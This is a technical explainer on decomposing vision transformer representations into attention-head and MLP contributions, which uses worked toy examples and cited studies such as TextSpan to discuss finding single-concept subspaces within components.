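# Finding single-concept subspaces inside the attention heads and MLP blocks of vision transformers

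## How a vision transformer's output splits into contributions from heads and MLP blocks

A vision transformer is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, which other programs can use to classify the image, find similar ones or match it with a caption. This vector, called the image's representation, is a sum in which each term comes from one identifiable part of the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, use the sum to work out which parts supply information about properties such as colour, shape and place. Parts and properties often don't match one to one, because one part can supply information about several properties at once. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) splits the representations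 of a range of models into these terms, but leaves open whether directions or subspaces within a single part's term correspond to single properties.

### Patches, tokens and the residual stream

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built the vision transformer by changing the transformer, by then the standard architecture for text, as little as they could. The network cuts the image into square patches and flattens each patch into a list of pixel values. A learned matrix converts each list into a vector of fixed width, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. These vectors are the image tokens. The network places one extra token in front of them, the class token, which starts out identical for every image and corresponds to no patch. Information from the image tokens is added to it during the computation, and its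 final state serves as the representation of the image.

Our running example is ViT-L/14, a large model that uses patches 14 pixels on a side. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 16 rows of 16 patches, which become 256 image tokens. The model adds one class token, and each token is a vector of 1,024 numbers. The tokens pass through 24 layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens with 16 attention heads that work in parallel. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token to 4,096 numbers, a nonlinear function transforms them, and a second matrix reduces them back to 1,024.

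The attention block and the MLP block each compute a vector for every token and add it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of language models, and the name is also used for vision models. From here on, a component is one attention head or one MLP block. ViT-L/14 has 384 heads and 24 MLP blocks, so it has 408 components.

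### The sum

Write $Z^{l}$ for all the tokens after layer $l$. One layer performs two additions:

$$\hat Z^{l} = Z^{l-1} + \mathrm{Att}^{l}(Z^{l-1}), \qquad Z^{l} = \hat Z^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l}).$$

Now substitute the first equation into the second, the result for layer 1 into layer 2, and so on up to the last layer $L$, and keep only the class token. Whatever any block added along the way is still there as a term of its own:

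$$z_{\text{final}} = z_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{Att}^{l}_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{MLP}^{l}_{\text{cls}}.$$

Each attention layer's term splits further into one term per head. The layer is usually described as joining its heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the resulting vector by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this gives exactly the same result as cutting the matrix into blocks, one per head, multiplying each head's output by its own block, and adding the products.

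Inside a head three things happen. The head multiplies every token $z_i$ by a value matrix $W_V$, which in ViT-L/14 shrinks it from 1,024 numbers to 64. It then averages these short vectors using attention weights $\alpha_i$, which are positive and sum to 1. Finally it multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to 1,024 numbers. The two matrices act one after the other on the same vector, so they collapse into a single matrix, and the head's contribution is

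$$c^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}, \qquad W_{VO}^{l,h} = W_O^{l,h} W_V^{l,h}.$$

The value-output matrix $W_{VO}$ is fixed after training and determines what the head can copy, while the attention weights change with every image and determine which tokens it copies from. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the weights select a patch that shows an apple, and the matrix reads "redness" from that patch and writes it to the class token.

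Put together, the full decomposition reads

$$z_{\text{final}} = z_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{l,h}\sum_{i} \alpha_i^{l,h} W_{VO}^{l,h} z_i^{l-1} + \sum_{l} \mathrm{MLP}^{l}_{\text{cls}}.$$

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, applied the decomposition in this form to image models. For ViT-L/14 it has 409 terms if each head counts once, and nearly 100,000 if each head counts once per token. One can sum the per-token terms in any useful grouping, such as over tokens to get one vector per head, or over heads and layers to get one vector per image position, which yields a heatmap. The second grouping needs some care because earlier attention layers have already mixed other patches into the token $z_i^{l-1}$ that enters layer $l$.

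$W_{VO}$ is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, but everything that passes through it is first reduced to 64 numbers. The head's output therefore stays within the same 64-dimensional subspace of the 1,024-dimensional stream for every image (plus a constant offset from the biases), and a search for single-concept subspaces inside one head is a search in 64 dimensions. An MLP block has no such bottleneck. The 384 heads cannot all have separate subspaces, because at 64 dimensions each they would need 24,576 dimensions.

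### Layer normalisation and direct effects

The equations above leave out layer normalisation. Before each block, and again after the last layer, the network subtracts from each token the mean $\mu$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned vector $\gamma$ and adds a learned vector $\beta$. Dividing by $\sigma$ is not linear, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole token, so normalising each contribution with its own $\sigma$ and adding the results does not generally give the network's output.

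Gandelsman and colleagues get round this by running the image through the network, recording $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and then treating both as constants. The normalisation then reduces to a multiplication by $\gamma/\sigma$, which they absorb into the next matrix, and a shift, which they divide equally among the terms they are splitting. The normalisations before the blocks complicate the split even less, because the sum includes only the blocks' outputs. Their one effect is that a head multiplies the normalised token instead of the raw one. The recorded $\sigma$ is correct for that image, but it depends on all the terms together, so removing one large contribution would change the scale of the others.

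A more serious restriction is that the sum, though exact, captures only direct effects. A head in layer 5 adds a vector to the class token, and that vector counts as its contribution. The same head also adds vectors to the image tokens, and a head in layer 22 may transform that information and add it to the class token. The result counts entirely as layer 22's contribution. A component with a tiny contribution may therefore still be indispensable, because later components depend on it.

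### Other architectures

One can derive the sum by hand for the plain vision transformer. Swin and MaxViT, two later variants, restrict attention to windows or grids of patches and merge or pool tokens between layers, and some models average all their tokens at the end instead of using a class token. Balasubramanian and colleagues automated the derivation with an algorithm called RepDecompose. It works backwards from the final representation through the computation graph, the record that deep-learning software keeps of every operation in a forward pass. At an addition, it follows both branches. At a linear operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a pooling step, it decomposes the input, then applies the operation to each piece and divides any constant equally among the pieces. Where heads are joined end to end, it treats the long vector as a sum of vectors padded with zeros, one per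 head. It stops at nonlinear operations. Without further limits, the algorithm would continue from each component into earlier ones and also return indirect terms, whose number grows very quickly, so the researchers cut the graph at each component's input. The pieces still add up to the representation. The convolutional blocks in MaxViT stay whole, even where a finer split might exist.

### CLIP and directions that sentences define

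A contribution is a list of numbers that doesn't indicate what it is about, but CLIP offers a way to attach words to it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training moves an image's vector towards the vector of its own text and away from those of the other texts. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how close they are. Both encoders end with a linear projection into a joint image-text space, which has 768 dimensions for ViT-L/14.

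The image projection $P$ is linear, so it can be applied to each contribution $c$ separately, giving a vector $Pc$ in the joint space. A sentence such as "Image with a red color" also has a vector $t$ in that space. The inner product $t \cdot Pc$ measures how far the component moves the image in the direction of $t$. The sum of these products over all components is $t \cdot Pz_{\text{final}}$, so the match between an image and a sentence can be split into one term per component. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to label heads and found that some deal mostly with one property, such as shape or location.

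The labels depend on how well sentences and images align in CLIP's joint space, and this alignment is imperfect. Image vectors and text vectors tend to occupy different regions of the space, a gap that Gentile and colleagues correct for before comparing the two. Many vision transformers have no text encoder. For those, Balasubramanian and colleagues train one linear map per component into CLIP's space, with a penalty that keeps each map close to a rotation or reflection so that features that are strong in a contribution stay strong after mapping.

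### Subspaces, projectors and the two ways of finding directions

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. An orthonormal basis for it is a set of mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 whose linear combinations make up the subspace. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix $B$, then $BB^\top$ is a projector, which means that multiplying a vector by it keeps the part that lies in the subspace and removes the rest.

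Consider a toy head in a stream of only three dimensions, with value-output matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 & 0 \\ 8 & -3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a constant offset of (1, 1, 2). Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces $s_k u_k v_k^\top$, where the $u_k$ are orthonormal, the $v_k$ are orthonormal, and the strengths $s_k$ are positive and run from large to small. This matrix has two pieces:

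| Strength | Reading direction $v$ | Writing direction $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |

Each row acts as a channel. The head measures how much of $v$ its input contains, multiplies that amount by the strength, and writes the resulting amount of $u$. Some papers represent tokens as rows and others as columns, which swaps the "left" and "right" singular vectors, but "reading" and "writing" mean the same in both. The toy head has two channels in three dimensions, while a head in ViT-L/14 has 64 channels in 1,024 dimensions.

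Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from outputs instead of weights. Suppose four images give the head the inputs (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). The outputs are (7, 9, 2), (−5, −7, 2), (5, −2, 2) and (−3, 4, 2), with mean (1, 1, 2). PCA subtracts the mean and finds the direction along which the outputs vary most. Here that direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which accounts for 80% of the variance. The second principal component, (0.8, −0.6, 0), accounts for the other 20%. In practice, one computes both by subtracting the mean from the table of outputs and applying SVD.

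Here the principal components coincide with the writing directions only because the inputs line up with the reading directions. If the third and fourth inputs were three times as large, (0.8, −0.6, 0) would become the first principal component, with 69% of the variance, even though the weights had not changed. SVD uses only the weights and describes what a head can write, while PCA describes what the head wrote on a particular collection of images.

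### Mean ablation

Mean ablation tests how much a contribution matters by replacing it with its average over a dataset and measuring the change in the model's accuracy. This removes whatever distinguishes one image from another but keeps the contribution's constant part, such as the offset in the toy head. Setting the contribution to zero would also remove that constant part, which later steps usually rely on. When Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they found that the last four attention layers carry most of the direct effect in CLIP and the MLP blocks carry little of it. Late layers don't matter as much in every model. Balasubramanian and colleagues ablated layers one after another from the end, and accuracy fell to zero after a few layers for CLIP and DINOv2, but only after more than half the layers for models trained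 on ImageNet itself. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) applies SVD and mean ablation outside transformers, to pairs of neurons and attention heads in a convolutional version of CLIP.

With a projector, one can ablate part of a contribution and leave the rest alone. If $\bar c$ is the average contribution, then

$$c' = c - BB^\top (c - \bar c)$$

resets the contribution to its average inside the chosen subspace and changes nothing outside it. In the toy example, take the subspace spanned by (0.6, 0.8, 0). The first two outputs both become (1, 1, 2), so nothing distinguishes them any more, while the third and fourth stay exactly as they were. If the first pair of images had differed only in colour and the second pair only in shape, this edit would have erased colour and left shape intact. The numbers here make it come out that way. SVD and PCA both rank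 directions by size, and neither has any reason to give colour a direction to itself.

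## Why a whole component rarely isolates a concept, and what the proposal asks for

A few attention heads in CLIP come close to handling a single attribute. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the 64 heads in the last four attention layers of ViT-L/14 and found heads for counting and for location, in which many separate directions track different aspects of the one property. Most of the evidence since then suggests that heads and MLP blocks usually handle more than one attribute, which is why one has to look for subspaces inside them. If each component handled only one, comparing two images by colour would just require adding up the contributions of the colour components.

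### Components and attributes match many to many

Balasubramanian and colleagues looked for such roles in CLIP and five other models. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT learned from ImageNet's labels, while DINO and DINOv2 learned from images without labels. They split the last layers of DeiT, DINO and DINOv2 into 65 components each, those of Swin into 134 and those of MaxViT into 156. They then scored every component for attributes such as colour, texture, shape, fabric and location, using a correlation explained in the next section.

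A single component often carried several attributes, and many components often shared the same attribute, especially in the models trained on ImageNet. For instance, a large share of DeiT's components could be used to find pictures of forests and beaches. In Swin and MaxViT, single components responded weakly to every attribute, but groups of them identified an attribute well.

Their image-retrieval experiment gives a rough idea of how large such groups are. For a given attribute, they picked the few components whose score on it most exceeded their scores on every other attribute, added up those components' contributions, and searched for images with a similar sum. With a leopard-print handbag as the reference, the pattern components returned leopards and the fabric components returned other glossy bags. The sums needed about three components in most models and about nine in Swin and MaxViT,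 though the researchers tuned these numbers image by image. The results didn't resemble the reference at all when the sum included too few components. Including too many made them resemble it in every respect, as one would expect if each added component brings its other attributes along.

The layer ablations described earlier are consistent with this, because the four models trained on ImageNet (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT) tolerate losing far more layers than CLIP and DINOv2 do. Removing MaxViT's last four layers barely affects its performance. DINO was trained without labels, yet it behaves like DeiT and unlike its successor DINOv2, so the choice of training images seems to matter more here than the use of labels. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet models store useful information redundantly across layers. However, six models that differ in many ways are weak evidence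 about causes. The test also measured only information that helps to name the object in a photograph, and information about colour or texture could be distributed differently across layers.

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) measured how mixed CLIP's heads are. They took the five sentences that best describe the variation in a head's output, had ChatGPT name the common theme, and had three language models judge which of the sentences fit it. One head labelled "Animals" scored five out of five, with sentences about grouse, donkeys, penguins, reptiles and leopard-print patterns. A head labelled "Material" scored three because carved wood, woven fabric and shattered glass fit, but "Nighttime illumination" and "A photo of food" don't. A head labelled "Professions", at the bottom of the range, had sentences about pizzerias, a motor race, street fashion and a leg.

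They also found that removing the heads with perfect scores from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 cut accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, from 78.1% to 63.9%, while removing the heads with the lowest scores cut it only to 76.4%. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 86.3% without the perfect-scoring heads and to 86.0% without the lowest-scoring ones. Madasu and colleagues suggest that larger models have more redundancy or more distributed representations. But size doesn't have a uniform effect. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) measured how often several heads receive the same label. Larger CLIP models generally had fewer shared labels than base models, but OpenAI's larger models had more.

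*DeAR* (2026) grades heads by the entropy of their labels over colour, shape, texture, object and location, and calls heads with intermediate values "mixed". *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) disables heads instead. It counts a head as polysemantic, meaning that it carries several distinct concepts, if disabling it significantly changes how the model separates pairs that differ in one attribute, such as a red and a blue square, and also pairs that differ in another. The number of polysemantic heads therefore depends on the threshold for a significant change.

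A concept can also be represented in a small number of heads that all represent other concepts too. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) found a small set of heads for each concept it studied, in language models and vision transformers, but these sets may overlap. Some methods avoid this complication by assuming separation. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), for example, assumes that distinct parts of a concept, such as its visual and lexical sides, lie in separate heads. CLIP has mixed heads, which is a reason to check that assumption case by case.

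### One subspace across many heads

If a subspace runs through every head, choosing the right heads cannot isolate or remove it. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) found such a subspace in the keys, in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector, computed from one token, with a key vector computed from each token, so keys help determine which tokens the head attends to.

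The researchers gave each model an image of white noise, collected the last layer's keys for all patches and applied SVD. They kept the leading directions along which neighbouring patches had similar values. White noise has no spatial structure, so any smooth pattern must come from the model. They named the subspace spanned by these directions after pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces and other patterns in random stimuli. It takes up 62 of 768 dimensions in DINOv2-B, the base-sized DINOv2, and 13 of 768 in DINOv3-B. On natural photographs, it holds 53% and 65% of the variance, respectively.

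In each of DINOv2-B's 12 heads, between 44% and 66% of the key energy (the sum of the keys' squared lengths) lies in the subspace. The share varies more across heads in DINOv3-B, where it is 68–85% in five heads and 36–46% in the other seven.

This difference affects object discovery, which groups patches with similar keys to draw a box around the main object. The score is the percentage of images where the box is close enough to the true one. In DINOv3, the cleanest head, meaning the one with the least of the subspace, scored 65.8, 71.5 and 59.0 for the three model sizes. All heads together, with the subspace scaled down, scored 65.5, 67.8 and 59.0. In DINOv2 no head was clean, so the cleanest one did no better than the unaltered keys. Scaling the subspace down did help there, raising DINOv2-B from 47.7 to 65.4 on the full dataset, whereas scaling down 62 random directions gave 39.9.

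This is good evidence that editing directions can work where selecting heads fails. However, it concerns keys, not head outputs, so the percentages can't be carried over to contributions. The subspace also holds a spatial pattern that the model imposes on any image, rather than an attribute such as colour.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) addresses whether each head has its own job (the modular view) or heads contribute partial and entangled signals (the distributed view). The method first writes each token as a sum of three parts: the average over all images and positions, the typical deviation at the token's position, and a remainder called content. It then applies SVD to the matrix that turns a pair of tokens into an attention score. This gives 64 modes per head, each consisting of one direction for the query and one for the key. Finally, the method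 measures how much of each mode's strength comes from the average, position and content.

This analysis covered a ViT-B/16 trained with labels and DINOv2-B, using 5,000 ImageNet images. Each model has 9,216 modes across 12 layers of 12 heads. Most modes were fairly pure, and whole heads also fell into types, which favours the modular view. But according to the appendix, the finest specialisation is in modes rather than whole heads, because modes within one head often do different work. The supervised model concentrates its energy in a few strong modes per head, while DINOv2 spreads it over many.

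That pattern is encouraging for splitting heads into meaningful subspaces, but it comes from the part of the head that computes the attention weights. "Content" also covers everything that varies from image to image once position is accounted for, so a mode that deals only with content could still mix colour with shape.

### The open question

Balasubramanian and colleagues studied whole components and did not divide them further. They write in their appendix on limitations that "it is still unclear if we can identify certain directions or vector subspaces" within a component's contribution that are strongly associated with one property. They thought a finer decomposition, together with an analysis of indirect effects, might answer this. Two years later, the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) still describes separating the functions within a single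 head as an open research challenge. Ablating whole heads can't separate them, the review explains, because ablating a head with several unrelated functions disrupts them all, and the experimenter can't tell which function made the head matter.

To state the task precisely, take a component's contribution $c$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and a subspace of $k$ dimensions. Let the columns of $Q$ be an orthonormal basis for it, so that $QQ^\top$ is the projector (written $BB^\top$ earlier). Then

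$$c = \underbrace{QQ^\top c}_{\text{inside}} + \underbrace{(I - QQ^\top)\,c}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The split is exact for any $Q$, and because the two parts are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to that of $c$. The hard part is to find a $Q$ for which the split means something. A subspace isolates a concept if it meets five requirements:

1. The concept is readable inside. A simple classifier that sees only $Q^\top c$ can tell, say, red objects from green ones.
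2. Other concepts are not readable inside. The same $k$ numbers don't reveal the object's shape or texture; if they do, there is leakage.
3. The concept is not readable in the remainder.
4. Changing the inside part changes the model's behaviour as the concept predicts. If the inside part from a photograph of a green apple replaces that of a red one, the model should treat the apple as green and otherwise as before.
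5. The dimension $k$ is small compared with the space in which the component writes.

This list of requirements is this reference's own, and most papers test only some of them. The requirements belong together because each is easy to meet alone. A head's entire 64-dimensional output space leaves no information about a concept in the remainder, but it also contains all the head's other concepts. A single direction that correlates with redness can be used to detect red, but a second copy of the information may lie elsewhere.

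The toy head from the previous section meets the first three requirements. Its outputs were (7, 9, 2) and (−5, −7, 2) for two images that differ in colour, and (5, −2, 2) and (−3, 4, 2) for two that differ in shape. With $Q$ equal to the single column (0.6, 0.8, 0), the inside coordinates $Q^\top c$ are 11.4, −8.6, 1.4 and 1.4, so the colour pair is far apart and the shape pair coincides. In the remainder, both colour images give (0.16, −0.12, 2), while the shape images still differ. The fourth requirement can't be checked on four vectors, because it depends on what the rest of the model does with them.

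### A precedent from language models

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sets out similar conditions for language models. It considers a model's whole representation of a text, not a single component's contribution, and concepts such as verbal number, which distinguishes "walks" from "walk". Three of its conditions correspond to the proposal's: encapsulation (the concept can be read inside the subspace), containment (the subspace holds no other information) and erasure (the remainder doesn't contain the concept). A fourth, stability, is that the remainder keeps all the non-concept information, which should largely follow from containment.

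They also showed the problem with taking erasure literally, as the removal of all information about a concept. Suppose that a language model uses the verb "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Even if one removes exactly the direction that encodes number, the choice of verb still reveals it. In their example, all 0.88 bits of information about number remain, and removing them would require erasing the verbs too. Photographs have the same problem, since bananas are mostly yellow and fire engines often red. A classifier could infer "yellow" from a remainder that contains only shape, so the colour subspace would fail even if it captured colour correctly.

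The solution that Guerner and colleagues chose is to break the correlation artificially. They combine the inside part of one representation with the remainder of another, drawn independently, and measure information over these combinations. For a component's contributions to images $a$ and $b$, the same idea gives

$$c' = QQ^\top c_a + (I - QQ^\top)\,c_b.$$

Such vectors may never occur naturally, so a model's response to them is harder to interpret. A simpler safeguard is to test on images where the concept varies independently of everything else, such as the same object in several colours.

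In their experiments, a one-dimensional subspace held much of the information about verbal number and left other information relatively intact. By changing that dimension, they could control the number of the verb in text that two language models generated. The same procedure didn't work for grammatical gender in French. A concept can therefore be readable from a subspace without being controllable through it. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) adds that a linear classifier may exploit confounds and doesn't establish that the model uses what the classifier finds.

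That paper also warns about a common way to measure a concept's dimension, which is to train a classifier for the concept, remove the direction it uses, repeat until no classifier succeeds, and count the rounds. Rewriting the same representation in different coordinates, for example by stretching some axes, can change this count. Dimensions are therefore comparable only if the coordinates and the procedure are fixed.

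### Attributes, values and how many dimensions they need

Finding the colour subspace is a different task from finding the red direction. An attribute with $m$ values normally needs up to $m-1$ dimensions, because the average contributions for $m$ colours, for example, are $m$ points, which span at most $m-1$ dimensions once we subtract their common centre. Guerner and colleagues use the same count. A value such as red corresponds to a single direction, from the centre towards red's average.

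Suppose a head places red, green and blue at the corners of a triangle in a plane, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The colour subspace is the whole plane, and the red direction is the first axis. Removing the red direction leaves red at 0, green at 0.87 and blue at −0.87 on the second axis. Green and blue are as far apart as before. Red lies midway between them, so a linear classifier can't separate it from the other two, though a more flexible one can. Whether the edit removed the concept therefore depends on whether the concept is red or colour, and on which kind of classifier is used to test for it.

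Balasubramanian and colleagues described their eight attributes with 48 example values, including six colours, seven locations and five fabrics. If each attribute needs one dimension fewer than it has values, the eight would need 40 dimensions in total, which would fit into a head's 64 as perpendicular subspaces. But a realistic vocabulary of colours, places and animals is far larger, and a model may store more concepts than it has dimensions. A later section discusses this possibility, called superposition.

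### Adding subspaces from several components

Since one attribute often comes from several components, a subspace in one head will usually capture only part of it. The decomposition makes it easy to combine them. All contributions are vectors in the same space as the final representation, so their inside parts can be added. For a concept $p$ and a set $S$ of components, each with its own basis $Q_i$,

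$$z_p = \sum_{i \in S} Q_i Q_i^\top c_i.$$

To compare two images by colour, one would compute $z_{\text{colour}}$ for both and take the cosine similarity. The retrieval experiment with the leopard-print handbag used the sum $\sum_{i \in S} c_i$, which is cruder because it includes everything else that each chosen component carries. Balasubramanian and colleagues made models less dependent on misleading backgrounds by mean-ablating ten whole location components. With subspaces, one could instead reset only the location part of each component.

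Projecting the finished representation can't give the same result. Suppose one head writes colour along some direction and another head writes shape along the same direction. The two amounts are separate until the heads' outputs are added, after which no projector can recover how much of the total was colour. Such overlaps are unavoidable in ViT-L/14, which has too many heads for each to have a separate subspace.

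The combined $z_p$ needs its own test for leakage. A trace of shape in each of nine colour subspaces may be too weak to detect in any one of them, but the traces can build up in the sum if all nine point the same way. In Swin and MaxViT, where single components respond weakly and groups respond well, colour itself might be readable in the sum but not in any single component. A search that examines one component at a time would then miss it.

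## Finding subspaces from a head's outputs with text and principal components

A natural first step in finding concept subspaces is to record a head's outputs for many images and search those vectors for meaningful directions. CLIP represents sentences as vectors in the same space, so a direction can come with a text label. Principal components can be found without text, but someone then has to work out what they represent.

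### How TextSpan labels a head

Gandelsman and colleagues found the roles of CLIP's heads with an algorithm called TextSpan. It chooses a small set of sentences $\mathcal{T}$ whose vectors account for as much as possible of the variation in one head's output. For contributions $c_1,\dots,c_K$ to $K$ images, all mapped into the joint image-text space, the quantity to maximise is

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k-\bar c)\right\rVert^2,$$

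where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the span of the chosen sentences. PCA would solve this exactly if the directions could point anywhere. But each direction must belong to a sentence on a fixed list, so there is no closed-form solution, and TextSpan picks the sentences one at a time:

1. Project every candidate sentence's vector onto the space that the head's outputs occupy. Whatever a sentence has outside that space is irrelevant to this head.
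2. For each sentence, take the inner product with the head's output for every image, and compute the variance of the results.
3. Record the sentence with the largest variance.
4. Subtract that sentence's direction from all the outputs and all the other sentences, then return to step 2.

For example, the toy head from the first section has four outputs. After we subtract the mean, their coordinates along the head's two writing directions are (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5). The first two images differ in colour and the other two in shape. Suppose four candidate sentences have the coordinates below after step 1. For a sentence at $(a, b)$, the variance in step 2 is $50a^2 + 12.5b^2$.

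| Sentence | Coordinates | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Image with a red color" | (0.8, 0) | 32 | 0 |
| "A ripe tomato" | (0.6, 0.4) | 20 | 2 |
| "An oval" | (0.2, 0.9) | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| "A photo with the letter V" | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm picks the red sentence first and subtracts its direction, which sets the first coordinate of every vector to zero. The tomato sentence had the second-highest variance, but nearly all of it came from colour, so its variance drops to 2 and the algorithm picks the oval sentence next. Together, the red and oval sentences account for all of the toy head's output.

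*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) showed that TextSpan is almost the same as an older signal-processing algorithm, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit (SOMP), which approximates many signals at once with a few entries from a shared dictionary. SOMP uses a slightly different selection rule and, unlike TextSpan, doesn't subtract the overlap with earlier choices from the dictionary entries. TextSpan would choose the same sentences without this subtraction, and they would span the same space. After each round, the outputs are perpendicular to every sentence chosen so far, so the part of a sentence that overlaps with earlier choices contributes nothing to its inner products with the outputs.

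### The labels in CLIP's last four attention layers

Gandelsman and colleagues labelled 64 heads in ViT-L/14 using 3,498 candidate sentences from ChatGPT. They first asked ChatGPT for general image descriptions, then for more examples of patterns that appeared in the results, such as colours and letters.

To check that the sentences captured what matters, they replaced each of the 64 head contributions with its projection onto that head's 60 sentences and set all other components to their averages. Accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the intact model. Averaging the MLP blocks alone already reduces it to 74.12%, so the projections lowered accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points. This small drop is weak evidence, because a head's output spans only 64 dimensions and 60 independent directions cover nearly all of them. Stronger evidence is that ChatGPT's sentences did better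 than common English words or random vectors at every set size from 10 to 60.

The table lists the first sentences for some heads. Layer and head numbers start at zero, so 22.8 is head 8 in the second-to-last layer.

| Head | First sentences, shortened | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| 21.11 | Arizona desert; Alberta, Canada; Rio de Janeiro | Geographical location |
| 22.1 | semicircular arch; isosceles triangle; oval | Shape |
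| 22.7 | winter wonderland; springtime blooms; autumn leaves | Season |
| 22.8 | the letter V; the letter F; the letter D | Letters |
| 23.10 | six subjects; four people; the number 3 | Counting |
| 22.11 | charcoal gray; sepia-toned photograph; white backdrop | Colour |
| 20.5 | Samoa; urban nostalgia; the letter K | Unclear |
| 20.12 | old film effect; detailed illustration; beach sunset | Unclear |

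Colour dominates the first five sentences for at least four heads (21.0, 21.9, 22.10 and 22.11), but the colours differ between heads. Head 22.11 has mostly greys and sepia, while 22.10 has yellow, orange, green and pink. A colour subspace from only one of these heads would miss some colours. The paper isn't fully consistent about which head does what, since it lists five sentences about textures under 23.12 in the main text but under 22.0 in the appendix.

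Many heads have no obvious role, especially in layer 20. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent property, that the list may lack sentences describing its property, or that several heads may have a coherent role only in combination. We can't tell from the labels alone which explanation is right. Missing descriptions are the easiest problem to fix, because researchers can add sentences to the list, as Gandelsman and colleagues had already done for colours and letters.

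Even a clear label describes only part of a head's output. Basile and colleagues found that the first principal component of an average head in these four layers explains only 9–11% of its variance. No other direction explains more, so five sentences can account for at most about half of the variance in such a head's output. A head whose first five sentences are all about colour could therefore still encode much besides colour.

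### From a labelled basis to a concept subspace

TextSpan produces a basis for the whole head and labels each direction with a sentence. The sixty directions together don't isolate any single attribute, and one direction alone is too narrow to capture an attribute such as colour. An obvious next step is to group the directions by the attribute their sentences describe, for instance all the colour directions of head 22.11, and take the span of each group. Gandelsman and colleagues instead used the labels to choose whole heads, for example to remove the location heads from a bird classifier that relied too much on backgrounds.

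When we group sentences by concept, we have to decide how to handle a sentence that involves more than one. In the toy example, the oval sentence has the coordinates (0.2, 0.9), so it is partly about colour. If the shape subspace is the line through this vector, the two images that differ only in colour are 4.3 apart along it, compared with 9.8 for the two that differ in shape, so colour leaks into the shape subspace. If we instead use what is left of the oval sentence after step 4, the line points along (0, 1) and the two colour images have the same position on it. This works only because the red sentence came first and happened to have no shape component.

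If the list had lacked the red sentence, the tomato sentence would have been chosen first, with a direction of (0.83, 0.55) that mixes colour and shape. With that direction removed, the oval sentence's vector would have pointed along (−0.55, 0.83). Its label would still be "An oval", but an image would score higher on it for being less red. This is because the label describes the original vector, while the direction in the basis also depends on every sentence chosen before it.

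The subtractions don't change the overall span, so one can discard them and build each group from the original sentence vectors. The groups then keep their meaning but aren't perpendicular, a problem covered in "When concepts share directions". Some sentences also belong to several groups. For example, the first sentence for head 22.12, "Photo taken in Namib Desert", relates to both location and color because the desert is mostly orange.

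### Scoring components against an attribute

Whereas TextSpan starts from a head and identifies the concepts it represents, Balasubramanian and colleagues started from an attribute and ranked the components by their relevance to it. They encoded example values of each attribute, such as "blue color" and "green color", as CLIP text vectors and used the span of those vectors as the attribute's subspace.

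Let $b_1,\dots,b_k$ be an orthonormal basis for that span, $c_i$ a component's contribution in CLIP's space and $z$ the sum of all contributions. The component's score for attribute $p$ is

$$s_{i,p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{corr}\left(b_j\cdot c_i,\; b_j\cdot z\right),$$

where the correlation runs over the images in ImageNet's validation set. A component scores highly for colour if its own colour coordinates rise and fall with those of the whole representation. Its size has no effect, so a weak component can score as highly as a strong one.

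This procedure provides most of what is needed to define a concept subspace. The matrix with columns $b_1,\dots,b_k$ gives a projector that could extract the colour part of every contribution, but Balasubramanian and colleagues used the projections only to rank components, then kept the full contribution of each component they chose.
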